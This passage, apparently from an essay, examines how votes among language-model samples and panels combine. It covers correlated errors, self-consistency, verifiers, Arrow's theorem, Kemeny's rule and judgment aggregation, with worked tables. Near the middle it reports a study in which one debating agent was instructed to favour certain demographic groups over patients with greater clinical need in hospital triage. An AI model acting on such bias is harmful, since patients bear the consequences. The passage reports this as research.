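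Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group collectively "knows" the answers. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters under the formula for effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel was 72.0% accurate, while independent voters with the same individual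 error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel's accuracy was 14 and 8 points below the prediction for independent voters, and 6.5 and 2.5 points below that of its best member.

Kohli's answer key is itself a majority vote among 100 people, and a third of the items were those on which they disagreed most. Some answers counted as errors there may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. The errors were still far from independent on items where people largely agreed, since Kohli's 94% prediction already allows for some items being harder than others.

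When a plain majority vote is less accurate than the best single model, weighting the votes can close part of the gap. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) combined four models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The plain majority scored 89.3% and the best model 91.0%. Weights estimated from the pattern of agreement among the models, without an answer key, raised the vote's score to 90.4%. In a second test, predicting which mothers would drop out of a telephone health programme, the weighted vote scored 85.8% and the best model 85.3%.

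Voting may add little accuracy even when the panel's members are equally good. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models check other models' solutions against a reference answer. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time, and juries of three drawn from the top five judges added only 0.06 percentage points.

### When wrong answers coincide

Voting fails when the wrong answers concentrate on one option. To measure this, Althoubi calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. The table gives the results for two sizes of the open model Qwen3, which can run with its reasoning on or off.

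| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.10–0.14 | 0.19–0.26 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.16–0.22 | 0.25–0.59 |
| MATH-500 | 0.30–0.38 | 0.49–0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.59–0.60 | 0.75–0.77 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.61–0.65 | 0.74–0.77 |

The small number of options explains only part of the difference. If errors were random, two wrong answers to the same question would match a third of the time with four options and a ninth of the time with ten. On MMLU-Pro, wrong answers match about three-quarters of the time, so the models must strongly favour particular wrong options.

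These figures give a rough idea of how often a model must be right for the correct answer to win. If two wrong answers coincide with probability c, the most common wrong answer gets between c and √c of the wrong votes. With c = 0.2, as on AIME, the correct answer is sure to win a large vote if it gets more than 31%, and it may win with as little as 17%. With c = 0.75, as on GPQA-Diamond, it needs at least 43% and may need up to 46%. The values of c are averages, so individual problems will differ.

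The table also shows that reasoning makes errors coincide more often, which should make voting less useful. But reasoning also makes errors rarer. When Althoubi switched reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. These two effects roughly cancelled, so both groups of models achieved about a quarter of the possible gain on MATH-500.

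Voting works worst for small models on hard science questions, because their most common answer is often wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), Althoubi reports that voting over 64 samples lowered accuracy on 57% of GPQA problems for one model and 66% for another. The overall loss may still be small, because a model that is right 10% of the time on a problem can lose at most 10 percentage points on it.

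Different models also tend to give the same wrong answers. On the Colombian law questions, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a problem from the MATH benchmark wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time, even though they could write any number or formula.

The models' own confidence doesn't expose these shared mistakes. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, which makes 280 combinations. None was reliably better than a plain count. The weights changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases, and the new answer was right in 56% of those.

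### Does voting in mathematics depend on a verifier?

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues offer another explanation for why voting works in mathematics. They attribute it to *verifiers*, programs such as proof checkers or sets of software tests, which check candidate answers and filter out the wrong ones. On their account, agreement among answers is not a sign of truth.

Self-consistency contradicts this account because it improves accuracy without a verifier. Wang and colleagues call their method "entirely unsupervised". No program checked any of the 40 answers before the vote, and they used the answer key only to score the winning answer. PaLM's 17.9-point gain on GSM8K therefore came from agreement alone, as did its 6.3-point gain on commonsense questions, where Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say verifiers are not available. Althoubi's gains on MATH-500 did not involve a verifier either.

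The mistake is easy to make because a program *could* check the answers to mathematics benchmarks. The scattering of wrong numbers, described earlier, is a better explanation. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' own data support this for hard problems. When the most frequent answer on AIME was wrong, it made up 20% to 63% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. On the easier MATH benchmark it made up 65% to 87%, but the most frequent answer was seldom wrong there.

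A verifier can improve accuracy much more than a vote can. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, a single sample was right on 34.3% of GSM8K problems, and at least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4%. A perfect verifier would have reached 54.4%, while voting barely improved on a single sample. Agreement also cannot distinguish a unanimous correct answer from a unanimous wrong one. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent voters with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

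Overruling the majority without a reliable check is risky because it can replace correct answers as well as wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compares several ways of overruling it on competition mathematics, including further reasoning, running programs and asking another model. Asking another model could improve on a weaker model's vote, but showed no advantage over using the more accurate model from the start.

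### A million votes in a row

Voting has its most striking success in a task made up of a great many very easy questions. Meyerson and colleagues set a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which took 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move would have spoiled the solution. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length. Each request contained only the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. Their system accepted a move once it had a lead of three votes.

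The formula for the strength of a margin, given earlier, shows why this works. Suppose the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, about the rate Meyerson and colleagues observed for short replies. Without voting, its chance of making a million moves without a mistake is practically zero. With a required lead of three, a wrong move wins the vote only about once in a billion times, and the chance of a perfect run rises to about 99.9%. If the model got one move in a hundred wrong, that chance would be only about one in three with a lead of three, but about 99% with a lead of four.

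This calculation assumes that no particular move is much harder than the others. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, however, some moves were unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds of sampling to settle. The system discarded replies that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong and tended to be wrong on the same moves. This filter can be applied without knowing the correct move, so it isn't a verifier in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' sense.

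The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Under the given strategy, each position has exactly one correct next move, and the model's most common answer was correct every time. The model also didn't have to find the strategy, and a short computer program could have solved the whole puzzle. An agent working on a website, like the one Lee and colleagues tested, seldom works under such favorable conditions, since several clicks may be equally reasonable.

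## What does Arrow's theorem rule out when no answer is correct?

When a question has a correct answer, we can compare voting rules by how often they produce it. The software agent's choice between speed, security and readability has no correct answer, so we can't compare rules this way. We can still check whether a rule follows unanimous votes, or whether its results are consistent with one another. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings meets all five of a set of such requirements, though each seems modest on its own. His theorem extends a much older example by Condorcet.

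### A cycle among three voters

Suppose three voters rank the options A, B and C.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Every voter's preferences are transitive. Voter 1, for instance, prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. When the three vote on two options at a time, A beats B because voters 1 and 3 prefer it, and B beats C because voters 1 and 2 prefer it. If the majority's preferences were transitive, A would also beat C. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

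Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it. The order of the votes decides the outcome. If the group votes on A and B first and puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with A and C, B wins.

The software agent's vote could hide a cycle too. Four of its nine samples chose speed, three security and two readability, but those were only first choices. The full rankings might have been these:

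| Samples | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | speed, security, readability |
| 3 | security, readability, speed |
| 2 | readability, speed, security |

Speed then beats security by six to three and security beats readability by seven to two, but readability beats speed by five to four.

Cycles need not be common. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations (leaving out ties), and only 12 of these produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice notes that the proportion rises with the number of voters and options. If all combinations are equally likely, large groups should often have cycles, but even small departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

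### Why two options are safe

A cycle needs at least three options, so a single choice between two can't produce one. May's theorem, mentioned earlier, also gives majority rule a special standing when there are only two options. Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a short proof of the theorem for an odd number of voters.

With two options, a voting rule must side with the majority if it treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never makes an option lose because it gained votes. Suppose a rule instead let A win with two votes against B's three. Since the rule treats voters alike, A would win with any two votes. Since it also treats the options alike, B would win whenever B had two votes and A had three. If one of B's three supporters switched to A, A would therefore go from winning to losing by gaining a vote.

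This guarantee covers a single choice between two options. It doesn't extend to a series of pairwise choices among three options. In Condorcet's example, each of the three votes is a valid majority decision, but together they form a cycle in which every option loses to another.

With three options, reasonable procedures can also produce different winners. Grossi's example is a Roman Senate debate about a dead consul's freedmen, who may have killed him. The senators were split between acquitting, banishing and executing them. The usual procedure, a vote on guilt followed by a vote on punishment, would have led to banishment, which a majority preferred to either alternative. Pliny, who chaired the session and favoured acquittal, demanded a single three-way vote because acquittal had the most first choices.

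### Arrow's five conditions

Earlier writers had studied particular voting methods. Arrow considered every possible rule that takes a ranking from each voter and returns a collective result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
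- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking of the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties. It is therefore transitive.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y. If voters change their minds about other options but not about these two, the collective ranking of x and y stays the same.
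- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever the other voters want.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more voters has three or more options.

Majority voting on each pair of options meets every condition except social ordering, which it fails because it sometimes produces a cycle. A single cycle is enough to fail, because the conditions must hold for every possible combination of the voters' rankings. With three voters and three options, there are 2,197 combinations, including those with ties. The theorem therefore shows that every rule must break at least one condition, but not that any given rule will fail often.

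### How the proof works

The proof assumes a rule that meets the first four conditions and shows that one voter must be a dictator. For simplicity, we assume that no voter ranks two options as equal. A group of voters is *decisive* if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the collective ranking agrees with them, whatever the other voters prefer. The group of all voters is decisive by weak Pareto. The rest of the proof shows that smaller and smaller groups must also be decisive.

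The first step is to show that a group that wins one contest against everyone else can win every contest. Suppose the members of a group prefer A to B, all other voters prefer B to A, and the collective ranking puts A above B. By independence, the group wins this contest whenever the voters split this way. Now let the members rank A first, B second, and C third, while everyone else puts B first and ranks A and C in any order.

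The collective ranking must put A above B, because the group wins that contest. It must put B above C, because every voter does. By transitivity, it puts A above C. The other voters could rank A and C either way, and by independence only voters' preferences between A and C matter for this pair. The group's preference for A over C therefore always wins. Repeating the argument with the options in other roles extends this to every pair, so the group is decisive.

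The second step splits a decisive group of two or more voters into two parts and gives everyone the preferences from Condorcet's example:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | A, B, C |
| Second part of the group | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

The whole group prefers B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, the first part has prevailed over all other voters, who prefer C to A. If it doesn't, A is no higher than C and so is below B, which means the second part has prevailed over all other voters, who prefer A to B. By the first step, whichever part has prevailed is decisive.

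One can keep splitting the decisive group in this way until it has a single member. That voter is a dictator, so the rule breaks the fifth condition.

This argument depends mainly on Condorcet's cycle. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) makes the link explicit by proving another form of the theorem, in which any rule that meets the other four conditions must produce a cycle for some combination of rankings. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) uses decisive groups to prove a similar result for rules that draw on only part of a population's preferences.

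### What it costs to give up independence

Most voting methods in use avoid cycles by violating independence. The *Borda count* is the best-known example. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the three ABC voters | 6 | 3 | 0 |
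| Points from the two BCA voters | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B wins. C could not have won, because every voter ranks it below B, but removing it changes the result. With two options left, a first choice earns one point and a second choice none, so A beats B by three points to two, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A and B.

*Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) uses the term *contraction consistency* for the requirement that a winning option must still win when other options drop out, which the Borda count breaks here. Arrow's independence condition differs slightly because it compares two sets of preferences over the same options, and the Borda count breaks it too. If the two BCA voters switch to BAC, A gets eight points and B seven, so A overtakes B even though every voter still ranks A against B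 as before.

Arrow seems to have confused the two requirements. He illustrated independence with a candidate who dies after the votes are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this example doesn't fit his own condition, because the death changes which candidates are available without changing anyone's preferences.

There is a case for B, the Borda winner, because every voter ranks B first or second, while two of the five rank A last. A rule that satisfies independence can't use that information when it compares A with B. Whether a rule should use it is disputed. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that preferences about a third candidate who is actually on the ballot are relevant in any ordinary sense of the word.

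Counting first choices, as most AI systems do, also violates independence. In the nine rankings above, speed wins with four votes. If security drops out, its three votes go to readability, which then beats speed five to four.

### Other ways out

Designers can restrict which rankings are allowed. If the options lie on a scale, such as how many of the six hours to spend on security, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, then majority voting among an odd number of voters never produces a cycle. Designers can also collect numerical scores or grades instead of rankings, provided that these mean the same thing to every voter. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses scores when it averages the probabilities that debating agents give to each answer. A third possibility is to accept a single decisive voter.

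The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that relaxing transitivity, so that it applies to strict preferences but not to ties, still leaves power with a fixed group if the other conditions hold. Each member of that group can veto any collective preference.

### Do the conditions suit samples of one model?

Arrow's proof applies to any kind of voter. In 1954 May treated one person's criteria for comparing options as voters, to explain why people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats the metrics in an AI benchmark as voters, and there the ranking of two models can change when a third is added. But the reasons for wanting the five conditions depend on who or what is voting. Arrow had people in mind, so applying his conditions to samples from one model is an inference.

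Unrestricted domain seems reasonable for samples. A developer who writes the code for a vote usually doesn't know how the samples will rank the options, and so needs a rule that can handle any combination of rankings. The philosopher Susan Hurley rejects the condition where the voters are moral values, because a given value can rank a given set of options in only one way.

A social ordering may suit an agent better than it suits a society. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow expected groups to have a kind of rationality that belongs to individuals. His objection is weak when the votes determine what one agent does, since cyclic preferences could waste much of the agent's six hours, as described earlier.

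Weak Pareto also looks sound, except when a unanimous preference rests on beliefs that can't all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice describes two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Nine samples could likewise agree on speed for contradictory reasons.

Non-dictatorship is much harder to justify when the voters are samples of one model. Sen (1999) writes in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that a dictatorship sacrifices participation in political decisions and is insensitive to the differing interests of a population. Those are losses to people with claims of their own. Samples of one model have no obvious claim to equal treatment, and even if the model had interests, nine samples would not obviously be nine parties with different interests.

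The agent could therefore sample one complete ranking of the three aims from its model and follow it. In Arrow's terms, that sample would be a dictator, and this rule would meet the other four conditions.

Asking for the whole ranking at once matters because separate majority votes on each pair can produce a cycle. Suppose the model gives the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, and its answers to two-way questions follow the same proportions. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. If the agent holds a separate vote on each pair, taking more samples makes a cycle more likely.

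| Samples per pair | Chance that the three verdicts form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 9 | 63% |
| 101 | over 99% |

With more samples, each vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. Here those three answers form a cycle, so no single complete ranking can agree with all of them.

Following one ranking has drawbacks. Another sample might order the aims differently, so the agent has to store its ranking and keep to it. Otherwise, its choices will be consistent within a session but not between sessions. One sample may also contain a factual mistake that a majority would have corrected, such as a wrong estimate of how long a rewrite will take. The agent could settle such facts by measurement or by vote before asking for a ranking.

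A developer who doesn't want to rely on one sample could use the most common complete ranking. That works for three options, which have only six possible orders. Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the same one might never come up twice.

The agent has some reason to satisfy independence, which would keep it from changing its choice when an unrelated option disappears. Suppose it takes a new vote on first choices whenever its options change. Speed wins, and the agent starts work on it. An hour later, the company hires an outside firm to handle security, which removes that option, and readability now beats speed by five to four. The agent abandons its work on speed, although nothing about speed or readability has changed. If the firm then pulls out, the agent will switch back. Anyone who controls the list of options could deliberately cause these switches.

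Sometimes an option is removed for a reason that also affects the remaining options. If the company cancels the security work because it is about to replace the whole shop, speeding up the old code may be pointless too. But the reason to reconsider would be the planned replacement, which would matter just as much if security were still on the list.

The agent can avoid this problem by keeping to one stored ranking, or by taking a Borda count once over the full list and keeping the result. The Borda ranking would still depend on which options were on the original list, so it would still break Arrow's condition, but the agent would not keep changing course.

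Another argument for independence is that rules without it encourage strategic voting. Under the Borda count, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its main rival last. This is a real danger when several models act for competing companies, but much less of one when a developer samples a single model without telling it that there will be a vote.

The case for following one ranking fails when the votes express different people's wishes. Developers often train language models on human judgments about which of two responses is better. They commonly fit a *reward model* to these judgments, which gives each response a single score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a population's average preferences may contain a cycle even if every individual's are transitive, and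 that such scores can't represent a cycle. The scores also depend on which other responses were compared, a problem much like the Borda count's.

Munos and colleagues give an example in which three types of people are nearly equal in number and their combined preferences over three responses form a cycle. Training a model on scores for the responses makes it give the same one every time, and a tiny change in the population switches which one it gives. Their proposed method would have the model give each response about a third of the time. Non-dictatorship serves its original purpose here, because always giving one response ignores the people who wanted a different one.

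### Does the theorem apply to problem-solving?

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) applies Arrow's theorem to systems in which several language models discuss a problem and settle on an answer. Tillmann treats each model's solution as its preference and the final answer as the group's preference, and infers that no decision method is optimal.

This doesn't follow, because the review mostly defines problem-solving as answering benchmark questions that have a known correct answer. The best rule for such questions is the one that is right most often, and Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out such a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice, majority rule is the most reliable rule for a question with two answers that are equally likely beforehand, if Condorcet's assumptions hold. Under other assumptions a different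 rule may do better, as in the experiment where Ai and colleagues improved on a plain majority by weighting the votes.

Arrow's conditions aren't desirable in themselves when the aim is accuracy. If one model is far more accurate than the others, its ranking should decide the result, which makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense. A reliable test should also be able to overrule the models when they all prefer the same wrong answer, even though this violates Arrow's unanimity condition.

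Arrow's independence condition can also be an obstacle to finding a correct ranking. Suppose the agent's nine samples had ranked three patches by how fast they run, with patches A, B and C replacing speed, security and readability in the rankings. The patches have a true order, which each ranking estimates imperfectly. Grossi describes a method that goes back to Condorcet. It assumes that each voter orders any two options correctly with the same probability, above one half, and that voters' errors are independent. The most likely true order is then the one that agrees with the most individual comparisons.

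Here that order is A, B, C, which agrees with 17 of the 27 comparisons. It puts A above C even though five of the nine samples put C above A. The strong votes for A over B and for B over C are also evidence that A belongs above C. Using that evidence breaks independence, but ignoring it would make the estimate worse. If the samples had been ranking aims instead of running times, there would be no true order, so the votes on B could not be evidence of one.

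Tillmann's practical conclusions don't depend on the mistaken inference. Tillmann recommends comparing decision methods by their benchmark results, and warns that this is much harder outside benchmarks, where there is no generally accepted measure of success. Some of those harder cases are questions of preference, to which Arrow's theorem does apply. Even when questions have correct answers, a separate impossibility result applies to majority verdicts on connected yes-or-no questions.

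*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) offers a better example of where the theorem matters. In its experiment, two language-model agents held three rounds of debate to negotiate hospital triage, the decision about which patients to treat first. One agent followed a particular ethical framework. The other had either no such guidance or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater clinical need. The first agent partly offset the second's bias but did not fully persuade it.

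Doctors can check how ill each patient is, but no test shows how much weight to give to need, age or the chance of recovery. Debate might help if it leads the agents to rank the patients along a common scale, since majority voting among an odd number of voters would then produce a consistent ranking. If they still disagree about which considerations matter, any fixed rule for combining their rankings of three or more patients must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions. Letting one agent decide would be harder to defend here than in the software example, because patients would bear the consequences.

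## Does a correct answer make majority verdicts consistent with one another?

True statements cannot contradict one another, which suggests that votes on questions of fact should be free of cycles and contradictions. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, and enough of them vote independently, the majority's verdicts will almost certainly all be true and therefore consistent.

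Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a general version of this argument that covers estimates of quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. On each question the group adopts the median judgment, which is the majority verdict when the question is yes-or-no. If the voters are independent, equally reliable and competent on every question, the chance of an inconsistency approaches zero as the group grows. For example, if 101 voters have competence 0.6 on each of three linked questions, the majority is wrong on each question about 2% of the time, so all three majorities are right at least 93% of the time.

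Dietrich and List add that these assumptions are very unrealistic. The argument works fairly well for rankings, but it can fail completely when the answer to one question depends on the answers to others.

### Cycles as errors

In the earlier example, the agent ranks three patches, A, B and C, by how fast they run. In Condorcet's model, all orders are equally likely beforehand, and each comparison is right with the same probability p, above one half. The comparisons are independent, even when the same voter makes them, so a single voter can produce a cycle.

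Let M be the majority's accuracy on a pair. If the true order is A, B, C, the majorities form a cycle when only the verdict on A and C is wrong, or when only that verdict is right. This happens with probability M²(1 − M) + M(1 − M)², which simplifies to M(1 − M). When p is 0.6, one voter produces a cycle 24% of the time, nine voters 20% and 101 voters 2%. But in the earlier example of a model with cyclic preferences, more samples made cycles more likely.

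When there is a true order, a cycle is an error, and a good rule should repair it. The method that combined the agent's nine rankings of patches does this by choosing the order that agrees with the most individual comparisons. It is called *Kemeny's rule*, after John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959. Condorcet had worked out the cases of two and three options. Peyton Young later proved that, for any number of options, the rule gives the *maximum-likelihood estimate* of the true order, which is the order that makes the actual votes most probable.

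Grossi gives a short proof. Suppose an order agrees with k of the voters' N comparisons. If it is the true order, the probability of exactly those votes is pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Since p is larger than 1 − p, this probability is highest for the order with the largest k.

Grossi applies the rule to an example of Young's with 60 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 23 | A, B, C |
| 17 | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C |
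| 10 | C, A, B |
| 8 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. The order B, C, A agrees with 104 of the voters' 180 pairwise comparisons, A, B, C agrees with 100, and no other order agrees with more than 94. Kemeny's rule therefore chooses B, C, A, which overturns only the narrowest majority, A's over B. If each comparison has a 0.6 chance of being correct, these votes are about five times as probable under B, C, A as under A, B, C. If only first choices were counted, A would win.

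This method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives because it uses votes on other pairs as evidence. Here, if every voter moved C to the bottom without changing how they rank A and B, Kemeny's rule would put A above B instead.

In *Objective Social Choice*, Pitis and Zhang (2020) distinguish voting to make a collective estimate from voting to reach a compromise. Equal votes are natural in a compromise, but an estimate should give more weight to better-informed voters. In their model for two options, a voter who had timed each of two patches eight times would get about 2.8 times the weight of one who had timed each once.

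Kemeny's rule can also produce a compromise, since the order it picks has the fewest disagreements with the voters' rankings. The agent could use it to rank speed, security and readability. The result would be transitive, but the rule always returns a transitive order and would have done so even if the samples had ranked the aims at random.

### Which voting rules are estimates?

Other rules can be good estimates too, if voters make a different kind of error. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) ask which common rules are the best estimate under some model of error. They require that, once the correct outcome is fixed, votes are independent and follow the same probabilities for every voter.

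Plurality and the Borda count can each give the best estimate of the correct option, depending on how voters make mistakes. Plurality does so if, for instance, any ranking that puts the correct option first is twice as probable as any ranking that puts it lower. The Borda count does so if the probability of a ranking halves with each place that the correct option drops. Choosing between these rules therefore means assuming something about voters' mistakes.

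Some well-known rules fail. If the votes are independent and one option is the best explanation of two separate batches of votes, it must also be the best explanation of both batches together. The single transferable vote breaks this requirement. It repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Conitzer and Sandholm give this example:

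| Ranking | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 6 |

In the first batch, C drops out and A beats B by seven to six. In the second, B drops out and A beats C by seven to six. When the batches are combined, B and C have nine first choices each and A has eight, so A drops out first. No model with independent errors makes this rule's winner the best estimate of the correct option, although one such model makes its ranking the best estimate of the correct ranking. For several rules based on pairwise majorities, including the Copeland rule (which scores each option by its pairwise wins minus its losses), no such model does either.

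This matters for attempts to improve self-consistency. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) has a model rank several candidate answers in each response, then combines the rankings by the Borda count, instant-runoff voting or a third scoring method. Instant-runoff voting is the single transferable vote with one winner, so it has the weakness just described. It could still do well on a benchmark, because a model's actual errors may not follow the pattern that suits the Borda count.

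Conitzer and Sandholm show that if votes need not be independent, every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate under some model of error. For any rule, one can assume that voters never produce a combination of votes for which the rule gives a wrong result. Being an estimate in this sense is therefore no reason to trust a rule. Independence is also a doubtful assumption for samples from one model, which tend to make the same mistakes.

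### The discursive dilemma

Rankings of patches by speed suit the hopeful argument because every comparison can have a competence above one half. This is harder to achieve when one question depends on several others. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) illustrates this with a court case that the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described in 1986. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract (R). By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract prohibited a certain action (P) and the defendant did it (Q).

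| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent even though each judge's own verdicts are consistent. The majority holds that the contract ruled out the action and that the defendant did it, but also that the defendant isn't liable. This is the *discursive dilemma*. It can arise whenever a set of three or more statements is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. Here the statements are P, Q and "not R". Condorcet's cycle has the same structure, with the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A".

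Other voting rules have the same trouble. Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that, for a group of three or more voters and statements linked like P, Q and R, only dictatorship meets all of the following conditions:

- The rule accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, as long as every voter judges every statement.
- It always returns a consistent set of verdicts that covers every statement.
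- The verdict on each statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and in the same way for every statement. (This condition is called *systematicity*.)

A dictatorship here is a rule that always adopts one fixed voter's judgments. For some other sets of statements, the theorem also allows a rule that always adopts the opposite of one voter's judgments.

The proof resembles that of Arrow's theorem. A group of voters is *winning* if a statement passes whenever they accept it and everyone else rejects it. By systematicity, a group that wins on one statement wins on all of them. Suppose there are two winning groups, and the voters who belong to both accept P, Q and R, the rest of the first group accept only P, and everyone else accepts only Q.

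P passes because the voters who accept it are exactly the first winning group. Q passes because everyone in the second winning group accepts it, and List shows separately that a winning group still wins with more supporters. Consistency then requires R to pass, and only the voters who belong to both groups accept R, so the overlap between two winning groups is also a winning group. Taking overlaps repeatedly leaves a single voter, whose judgments the collective verdicts must follow.

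Changing the logic does not always help. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which majority voting is consistent under certain non-classical logics, and another in which the impossibility persists under non-monotonic logics, where new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

Group estimates of quantities can be inconsistent in the same way. In an example from Dietrich and List's 2026 paper, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of their other two figures. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a total of €2,900 billion, but the first two imply a total of €2,756 billion. Averaging has the same problem, since the average estimates of the first two quantities imply a total of €3,090 billion, while the average estimate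 of the total is about €3,016 billion.

Dietrich and List prove a similar impossibility theorem for such cases, and they doubt that a group should judge each quantity separately. An estimate of total output that ignores the estimates of workers and productivity leaves out relevant evidence. Kemeny's rule violates independence because it uses this kind of related evidence. One advantage of separate judgments is that no voter can sway the verdict on one question by misreporting an opinion on another.

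### When more voters make a contradiction more likely

The impossibility theorem shows that verdicts can be inconsistent, but not how often. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculates how likely inconsistency is under assumptions like Condorcet's.

Suppose a patch meets the company's standard for release (R) if and only if it stops the double charges (P) and leaves refunds working (Q). P and Q are both true, so R is true. Each voter judges P and Q independently and is right about each with probability 0.6. Voters accept R if and only if they accept both P and Q, so every voter is consistent. The majority verdicts are as follows.

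| Voters | Accuracy on P and on Q | Accuracy on R | Average over P, Q and R | Chance of inconsistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 36% | 52% | 0% |
| 3 | 65% | 30% | 53% | 12% |
| 9 | 73% | 19% | 55% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 7% | 59% | 64% |
| 101 | 98% | under 1% | 65% | 96% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 67% | 100% |

A benchmark that scored the three questions separately would show steady improvement from 52% to 67%, even though inconsistency among the majority verdicts goes from impossible to almost certain over the same range.

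The jury theorem explains both trends. A voter must be right about both P and Q to be right about R, and the probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Competence is above one half on P and Q but below it on R, so more voters make the majority more accurate on P and Q and less accurate on R. The hopeful argument fails because it assumes that competence on R is also above one half. List points out in *Collective Wisdom* that Condorcet's assumption of competence can't generally hold for all of several linked questions.

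The last column is the chance that the majorities accept both P and Q, minus the chance that a majority accepts R. For three voters this is 0.648² − 0.295, or about 0.124.

List proves that, as a group grows, the chance of inconsistent verdicts approaches 100% if P and Q are both true and competence on each is between 0.5 and √0.5, or about 0.707. If both are true and competence on each is above 0.707, the chance approaches zero, because voters are then more likely than not to be right about R too. It also approaches zero if P or Q is false and competence on both is above 0.5. In that case, a voter with competence 0.6, for example, would correctly reject R at least 76% of the time.

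Near the threshold, the chance of a contradiction changes slowly with group size. In one of List's examples, each voter has a 49% chance of accepting both P and Q, and the majorities are inconsistent 58% of the time with 101 voters and 78% of the time with 1,501. With a 51% chance, these figures fall to 42% and 22%.

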